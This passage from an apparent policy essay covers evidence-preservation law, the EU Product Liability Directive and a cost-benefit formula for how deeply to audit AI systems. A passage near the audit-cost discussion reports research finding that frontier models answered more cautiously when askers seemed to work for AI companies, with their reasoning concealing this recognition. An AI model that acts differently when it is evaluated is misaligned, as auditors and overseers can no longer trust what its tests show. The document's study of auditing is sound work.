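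Rule 37(e) applies only if the company should have preserved electronic information for a current or foreseeable lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it, and can't restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the missing records.

Under Rule 37(e), a judge can impose the harsher penalties only after finding that the company intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The judge may then presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or end the case in the opponent's favour. Carelessness is not enough, however serious its consequences. The newspapers that accuse OpenAI of deleting chat logs would have to prove this intent to get such penalties, and much of the proof would be in OpenAI's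 own records.

In *Zubulake*, Judge Scheindlin found in 2004 that UBS employees had deliberately deleted relevant e-mails, and she decided to tell the jury it could infer that the missing messages would have hurt the bank. The following year the jury awarded Zubulake about $29 million, but other evidence contributed to that verdict, so the amount doesn't measure the effect of the instruction. The requirement to prove intent dates from 2015, when the rule's drafters rejected earlier decisions that had allowed the same instruction for negligence.

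AI companies routinely overwrite logs and replace models. If a hiring vendor deletes an old model before anyone could foresee a lawsuit, Rule 37(e) provides no remedy. The rule also doesn't help when a company never recorded the information, as may be true of the applicants' ages in *Mobley*. In these situations, laws that require companies to keep records in advance, such as the AI Act's rules on logs, matter more than penalties for destroying records.

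### The EU's presumption of a defect

European claimants will soon have another remedy under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

If an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient a dangerous overdose, the patient must first present enough facts and evidence to make a claim for compensation plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has, such as dosing logs and test results. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge must consider everyone's legitimate interests, including trade secrets. The judge can impose confidentiality measures. If the cost and effort are proportionate, the judge can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence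 in an understandable form, which could help a patient who would otherwise get thousands of pages of raw logs.

If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the pump was defective. The patient doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer meant to hide anything. The court also presumes that the defect caused the harm if the harm is typical of that kind of defect, as dangerously low blood sugar would be after an overdose. The manufacturer can rebut both presumptions, but it would probably need to produce some of its own evidence to do so. The AI Act's fines for refusing access may also deter a company, but they don't help the patient's claim.

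The directive also helps when a manufacturer has cooperated but the technology is too complicated for the claimant to prove the case. The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely but still faces excessive difficulties in proving it despite the disclosure. The directive's introduction gives having to explain the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such a difficulty. However complex the pump, the patient would still need evidence that a fault in it was likely.

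A company that has lost its logs may be in a better position than one that refuses to hand them over, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence "at its disposal". The patient could still argue that the missing records made the case excessively difficult to prove. How readily judges accept that argument will affect how carefully companies keep records.

The directive covers death, injury, some property damage and loss of personal data files, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so a rejected job applicant could not use it. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive with similar evidence rules for fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

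Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Product Liability Directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025, leaving parliament about a year to pass it. Until a country does so, an injured person can't rely directly on the directive against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law to match the directive as far as possible, but they can't invent a presumption that contradicts national law. Products already on the market on 9 December 2026 remain under the 1985 rules, which contain no comparable duty to disclose evidence.

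### Limits on looking and limits on publishing

Companies have good reason to worry about leaks, because attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either incident, but it called both near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. An examiner with only black-box access could also do damage. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used such access to extract training data, copy a model's abilities or get around its safeguards.

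Users' privacy is a stronger objection in some investigations than in others. It was a serious concern when newspapers wanted millions of ChatGPT conversations. The Hugging Face inquiry mainly needed records of OpenAI's own agents during tests, so privacy would have been a weak objection to releasing them.

These arguments justify restrictions on copying and publishing more easily than restrictions on what a vetted examiner may see. A company can't lose a trade secret merely because an examiner checks that a set of transcripts is complete. But if the company chooses the evidence, the examiner may not notice what is missing, just as an examiner who sees only outputs may not notice false answers. The security conditions in the Illinois law would be easiest to defend if developers used them to control how auditors handle sensitive material, not to choose the sample they examine.

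METR's transcript test would suit many other examinations. The company would provide an unfiltered index of its records, and the examiner would pick entries at random and check whether those files were in the evidence supplied. If the examiner checked 100 entries and found no files missing, they could be 95% confident that the evidence included at least 97% of the records on the index. The index would not have to reveal much about the records' contents. But it could be incomplete, so the examiner would also have to compare it with something the company was less likely to have filtered, such as billing records for computing time.

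Someone other than the company should settle disputes over redactions. American judges can read disputed documents in private or appoint a neutral expert to do so. A voluntary inquiry could copy this by naming a referee in the contract before the examiner starts work. The referee would see the full report and decide whether each redaction protected a real secret or merely spared the company embarrassment. Companies might resist giving up the final say, but they would be better placed to agree to it before an incident than during one.

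## Weighing cost against benefit for three AI systems

Whoever settles a dispute over access has to decide whether the benefit of a deeper examination justifies the burden. American judges do this under the sixth proportionality factor, which compares the burden of producing evidence with its likely benefit, but they rarely put numbers on either. Most sector regulators measure the possible harm but not the burden of checking for it. A simple formula can combine the two and show which assumption the answer depends on, though it won't make the answer objective.

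### The gain from going one level deeper

Suppose an examiner can stop at access level *i*, perhaps outputs and documentation, or continue to a deeper level *j*, which adds the model's internals. The expected gain from continuing is

gain = *q* × *L* × *r* × (*d*ⱼ − *d*ᵢ) − (*C*ⱼ − *C*ᵢ).

*q* is the chance that the system has a serious fault, and *L* is the loss the fault would cause to everyone, not only to the company. *r* is the share of that loss that people could still avoid after the fault is found, since finding a fault rarely prevents all the harm. The two values of *d* are the chances of finding an existing fault at each level. *C* covers all the costs of an examination: the examiner's time, the company's time and the expected loss from leaks.

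All the figures in the following examples are illustrative. Take a hiring tool with a 10% chance of a serious fault, such as marking down older applicants, which would cost applicants and employers €5 million. Half of that loss would be avoidable. If deeper access raises the chance of finding the fault by 10 percentage points, the expected benefit is

0.1 × €5,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = €25,000.

The deeper examination costs an extra €60,000, so the examiner should stay at the shallower level.

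The second system is a clinical tool that looks for disease on scans, and the third is a frontier model. The frontier model has a lower *r* because its developer may find it hard to repair a dangerous ability or to undo the harm once someone has used it.

| | Hiring tool | Clinical tool | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious fault (*q*) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Loss (*L*) | €5 million | €50 million | €10 billion |
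| Avoidable share (*r*) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Increase in detection | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected benefit | €25,000 | €125,000 | €6 million |
| Extra cost | €60,000 | €120,000 | €2 million |
| Gain | −€35,000 | €5,000 | €4 million |
| Break-even *q* | 0.24 | 0.048 | 0.0067 |

Deeper access to the frontier model is worth the cost, even though that model is the least likely of the three systems to have a serious fault. But if the chance of a serious fault were 0.5% instead of 2%, the benefit would fall to €1.5 million and deeper access would cost more than it is worth. For the clinical tool, the cost and benefit are almost equal, so a small change in any of the numbers could change the conclusion.

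The break-even *q* is the extra cost divided by *L* × *r* × (*d*ⱼ − *d*ᵢ). Two people who disagree about the exact chance of a fault will still agree on whether the deeper examination is worth the extra cost if their estimates are both above this value or both below it.

The increase in detection is the hardest number to justify. In the experiments with planted faults, better tools raised the success rate by more than 20 percentage points in some cases and slightly lowered it in others. An increase of 10 points is plausible, but nobody has measured it for a commercial hiring tool or a hospital's scan reader.

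### A cheap test before the expensive one

An examiner can run a quick test before choosing between the two levels. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 clinical tools are faulty and 950 are sound, and that the test flags 80% of the faulty tools and 10% of the sound ones. It then flags 40 faulty tools and 95 sound ones, 135 in all.

A flagged tool has a 40/135 (about 30%) chance of a fault, well above the break-even value, while an unflagged tool has a 10/865 (about 1.2%) chance, well below it. So the examiner should look deeply at only the flagged tools.

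Deeply examining a faulty tool has an expected benefit of €50 million × 0.5 × 0.1 = €2.5 million. For the 135 flagged tools, the benefit is 40 × €2.5 million = €100 million and the cost is 135 × €120,000 = €16.2 million. The net benefit is €83.8 million, or €83,800 for each of the 1,000 tools, compared with only €5,000 per tool if every tool were deeply examined. The test is therefore worth running if it costs less than €78,800 per tool.

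Testing is valuable because the stakes are unclear until someone looks. Perfect knowledge of which tools were faulty would be worth €114,000 per tool, and even a fairly crude test would capture more than two thirds of that. The same test would be worth up to €9,800 for the hiring tool. If it flagged a hiring tool, the chance of a fault would rise to about 47%, which would change the decision.

For the frontier model, the test is worth about €570,000 if *q* is 2% and about €990,000 if *q* is 0.5%. It is worth more at 0.5% because that is closer to the break-even point, where a choice made without the test is most likely to be wrong.

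These values assume that deeper access helps as much with faults the quick test flags as with other faults. The test would be worth less if it mostly caught obvious faults that a shallow examination would have found anyway. It would be worth nothing if faulty systems passed as often as sound ones, which could happen with a sophisticated model. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes research by the non-profit laboratory Transluce, which found that frontier models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work for AI companies. The effect was small on average, but the reasoning of newer models no longer showed that they had recognised who was asking.

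### What compliance and audits cost

In 2021 the European Commission estimated that verifying one high-risk AI application would cost €3,000 to €7,500. Auditing the provider's quality management system, the internal procedures that keep its work up to standard, would cost another €1,000 to €2,000 a day. At those daily rates, the extra €60,000 for the hiring tool would pay for 30 to 60 days of an auditor's time. That is a generous allowance for one tool, although prices have risen since 2021.

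The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the total cost of compliance across the EU at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI. Verification could add another 2–5%.

Critics of the AI Act have often cited much larger figures, saying that it would add 17% to the cost of AI and cost a small business up to €400,000 for one product. Both numbers trace back to a study for the Commission by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. According to DataGuidance's summary, the study found that compliance would cost an average of about €30,000 a year for an AI product, or roughly 17% of the investment in it.

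The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, applied the 17% to all AI investment and concluded that the Act would cost more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by the study's own researchers, called this grossly exaggerated. They had assumed that only about 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, which by itself would cut the total to around €3 billion. The 17% also applied only to companies that were not already doing any of the required work, and most companies test their products for accuracy even when the law doesn't require it.

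The €400,000 seems to come from adding two figures in the CEPS study, which estimated that a completely new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The highest set-up cost plus one year's maintenance is €401,400. Tech Monitor quoted one critic who called such a bill a "truly exceptional case", because most of the companies affected already have such a system. Mueller, who had made the calculation, stood by it and pointed out that the set-up costs came from the study.

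CEPS has the stronger argument, but its correction had limited effect. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) both repeat the €400,000 and the 17% as upper estimates, without saying that these figures are for a company starting from nothing.

The dispute matters for the formula because *C*ⱼ − *C*ᵢ should include only the extra cost of the deeper examination. A company has to pay for its quality management system however closely anyone examines its model. If it cited €400,000 in compliance costs to oppose a request for the model's internals, most of that money would be irrelevant.

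Audits of frontier developers cost far more. Based on estimates by Brundage and colleagues, moving from their first assurance level to their second would cost at least $400,000 more, and continuous audits at the highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. The €2 million in the example falls between these two figures. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make audits cheaper, but add that higher stakes may justify spending more on computing power, which could cancel the saving. METR's six-day inquiry at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing credits, in addition to the researchers' time.

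### Too few examiners

An examination can be worth its cost and still not happen because nobody is available to do it. In 2021, before legislators added the rules on general-purpose models, the Commission expected the AI Act to require five full-time staff at EU level and between one and 25 in each member state. By 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, and most of those in its safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that 36 people work in the unit that evaluates frontier models.

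If one thorough evaluation took six people half a year, 36 people doing nothing else could complete 12 a year, or about one for each developer that had trained a model above the EU's compute threshold by mid-2025. But they also have to read documents, answer complaints and prepare cases, so the real number would be much lower. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that limited staff and money have already hampered enforcement.

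The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the original proposal for the July 2026 amendments, estimated that the AI Office's new duties over AI systems and a testing programme would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of them transferred from other work. It budgeted about €7.7 million for 2027, or roughly €146,000 per post. At that rate, €60,000 would pay for one examiner for about five months.

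The proposal also estimated that businesses and public authorities would save between €297 million and €433 million. It gave no comparable figure for any harm that later or lighter checks might fail to prevent, because the Commission regarded the changes as technical and expected them not to affect the protection of rights. A reader applying the formula would therefore have figures for the costs but not the benefits.

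National authorities are further behind. Only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026).

Private auditors are scarce too. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role on the development team. He also said that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need to talk to people. If he is right, paying for more data but not more experts may not raise *d*.

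When examiners are scarce, a positive gain is not enough to justify an examination, because the same people might do more good elsewhere. Examiners should compare the benefit per euro, which is €3.00 for the frontier model, €1.04 for the clinical tool and €0.42 for the hiring tool. If an authority followed this ranking strictly, providers of hiring tools would soon notice that it never examined their products.

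A lack of staff can also reduce *r*, the share of the loss that a finding prevents. New York State's comptroller concluded that New York City's enforcement of its hiring law was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt list inconsistent handling of complaints and incomplete records among the problems, and report that the city agreed to most of the recommended changes.

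Fixing such problems may be worth more than deeper access. Suppose the shallow examination already finds 40% of serious faults in hiring tools. If better enforcement raised the avoidable share of the loss from 0.5 to 0.7, the benefit would be 0.1 × €5 million × 0.4 × 0.2 = €40,000, compared with €25,000 for the deeper examination.

### Who pays

The formula treats a euro of cost the same whoever pays it, but the people who decide on access care who pays. Suppose the frontier developer would pay the whole €2 million for the deeper examination but bear only 10% of the losses from a serious fault. Its expected benefit would be €600,000, so it would refuse an examination that brings society a net gain of €4 million. It would agree voluntarily only if it bore at least a third of the losses. Conversely, an examiner that pays nothing has no financial reason to avoid making nearly worthless requests.

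The examined company pays under most schemes for examining AI, including New York City's bias audits, the EU's platform audits and the coming audits in Illinois. It does not pay for an AI Office investigation that finds nothing wrong. Cooley notes that Illinois and New York also charge large frontier developers assessments to fund the administration of each state's law.

Making the company pay for the audit is fair in that the company created the risk and profits from the system, but it also gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would let the examined company pay at their two lower assurance levels, with safeguards at the second such as limits on how much of the auditor's income can come from one client. From the third level up, they would require someone else to pay.

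A levy could separate payment from the choice of auditor. Developers would pay into a fund, and a public body would choose the auditors and pay them from it. The assessments in Illinois and New York show that legislators are willing to charge developers.

An auditor can also lose its independence without being paid by the company it audits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, told Krywko that this was a recipe for "cultural capture". The evaluators' access would increase *d*, but friendships with staff might make them less willing to report what they found.

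### What the rules would require for each system

No law applies the formula, but its results can be compared with existing rules. The table assumes that the clinical tool is a medical device that needs an outside assessment in the EU, and that the frontier model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and belongs to a developer with revenue above $500 million.

| System | EU AI Act | Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | One sector regulator |
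|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | The provider assesses itself, from December 2027. Authorities can then obtain documentation and data, and source code as a last resort. | Nothing, because the tool is far below the compute threshold | New York City's consumer and worker protection department: a yearly bias audit, a published summary and notice to candidates |
| Clinical tool | A notified body examines the documentation and data, and the trained model as a last resort, from August 2028. | Nothing, for the same reason | FDA: usually a review before sale, with more software documentation if a fault could kill or seriously injure someone |
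| Frontier model | The developer assesses and reduces systemic risks. The Commission can demand information and evaluate the model, including its weights. | A published safety framework and incident reports in all three states; a yearly outside audit in Illinois from 2028 | EU platform supervisors: a yearly outside audit if the model runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |

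For the hiring tool, the EU's rules roughly match the formula's result, since they keep routine scrutiny shallow and allow deeper scrutiny if an authority has a reason. But they would treat a tool with €50 million at stake the same way. The deeper examination would be worthwhile for any hiring tool whose possible loss exceeds €12 million, which could easily happen if a vendor sold the same tool to several employers. The Commission recognised this problem in 2021, when it noted that even a small company's software can affect millions of people.

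The clinical tool gets an outside review on both sides of the Atlantic, though the deeper and shallower options score almost the same under the formula. A quick test would help more here than a fixed rule, and the notified body can run one before asking for the trained model.

For the frontier model, the formula favours deeper access at a *q* of 2%. The EU allows this access but doesn't require it, while Illinois requires an audit that may not include examining the model. Illinois developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months, as Cooley explains. Those summaries could serve as a first test that takes little effort, but because the developer writes them, they may leave out faults it has overlooked or would rather not mention.

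Uuk reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so the platform rules already apply to one frontier developer. He also summarises an analysis by the policy researcher Lena-Maria Böswald, who points out that these rules cover how people use ChatGPT but not how OpenAI trains the model behind it. She wants the Commission's two enforcement teams to share their risk assessments, which could improve both teams' estimates of *q* with little extra work.

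Until the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin, buyers and insurers have to rely largely on voluntary checks. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that even then, the Act will require these systems to keep automatic logs but won't require the logs to show whether anyone has altered them. An examiner who relies on such logs may be less likely to find a fault than the amount of access suggests.

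### Disputed probabilities and the company's own figures

The examined company usually knows most about *q* and benefits if the examiner believes *q* is low, so the evidence it publishes can be misleading. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found only 14 bias audits under New York City's law. Most of these audits showed no serious disparity, but the researchers suspected that employers were withholding unfavourable ones because publishing evidence of discrimination could attract lawsuits. Gerchick and colleagues likewise found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

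Suppose 30 of 100 hiring tools are biased, and employers publish seven of the 70 favourable audits and one of the 30 unfavourable ones. One of the eight published audits then shows bias, which suggests that *q* is 12.5%. That is below the hiring tool's break-even value of 24%, so an examiner who trusted the published audits would choose a shallow examination, even though the true figure of 30% would justify a deeper one.

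Insurance premiums could provide an outside estimate of *q* × *L*, because an insurer that misjudges it loses its own money. They are not yet dependable for AI, because an insurer that excludes a risk doesn't publish a price for it. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' pending requests about excluding AI risks from their policies.

The company also supplies much of the estimate of *C*. An examiner with little time should check that estimate most carefully when the gain is close to zero, because a small overstatement could then reverse the decision. For the clinical tool, the company would need to overstate the extra cost by just over €5,000, or about 4%. The frontier developer would have to claim more than three times the true cost. A trial on a small part of the material, like the five tapes in *Zubulake*, can replace an estimate with a measured cost.

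A company can also make access actually expensive, for example by storing its records badly or providing slow tools. If the examiner accepted those costs without question, badly organised companies would get less scrutiny. It would be fairer to count only what access would cost at a competently run company and hold the examined company responsible for the rest. Brundage and colleagues suggest quick independent mediation when the two sides disagree about the burden. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they would have auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may do.

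### Rare disasters

For the frontier model, experience can't show whether *q* is 2% or 0.5%. Even if none of the 33 models known to have crossed the EU's threshold by mid-2025 had had a serious fault, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 9%. Ruling out a rate of 0.5% would take roughly 600 models without a serious fault. Those models would also have to be comparable to this one, and a more capable model may have faults that were impossible in its predecessors.

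The loss is just as uncertain, because a few extreme outcomes can dominate the average. If one serious fault in 100 led to losses of €1 trillion, that possibility alone would add €10 billion to *L* and double the benefit of deeper access, from €6 million to €12 million. No one has data that could show whether the rate is one in 100 or one in 1,000.

Averaging also makes a 2% chance of losing €10 billion equivalent to a certain loss of €200 million. Many people would pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster, as they do when insuring their homes. For a loss that society could not recover from, it may be better to set a tolerable failure rate first, as aviation authorities do, and then ask for evidence that the system meets it.

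Someone who wants unlimited scrutiny could exploit this uncertainty by imagining ever larger disasters. The formula offers some protection because it multiplies the loss by the increase in detection. An examination with no chance of finding the fault that would cause a disaster has zero benefit, however terrible the disaster. An examiner who cites an extreme risk should therefore have to explain how the requested material would reveal the fault behind it.

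### Rights that have no price

The €5 million loss for the hiring tool could represent 1,000 people who each lose €5,000 when the tool wrongly rejects them. Such a figure is easiest to calculate from lost wages, but a 62-year-old applicant has fewer working years left than a 30-year-old, so rejecting the older one appears to cost less. An examiner who used lost wages would therefore look less closely for discrimination against older applicants than for other kinds. The same calculation would value fair treatment less in badly paid jobs than in well-paid ones.

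One way around this is to calculate the cost of preventing a violation without putting a price on the violation itself. The deeper examination of the hiring tool would prevent an average of 5 wrongful rejections (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000) at an extra cost of €60,000, or €12,000 each. A legislator can decide whether that is acceptable without claiming to know what equal treatment is worth. The figure would be the same whatever the applicants' occupation or age.

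Some people would object that every applicant is entitled to a fair system, whatever it costs to check. Legislators can respect this view by setting a minimum examination that applies whatever the formula's result, much as the EU classed hiring tools as high-risk regardless of how much money was at stake. The formula would then be used only to decide whether to go beyond the minimum. But if the minimum is too demanding for the staff available, applicants screened by tools still awaiting examination get no protection from it.
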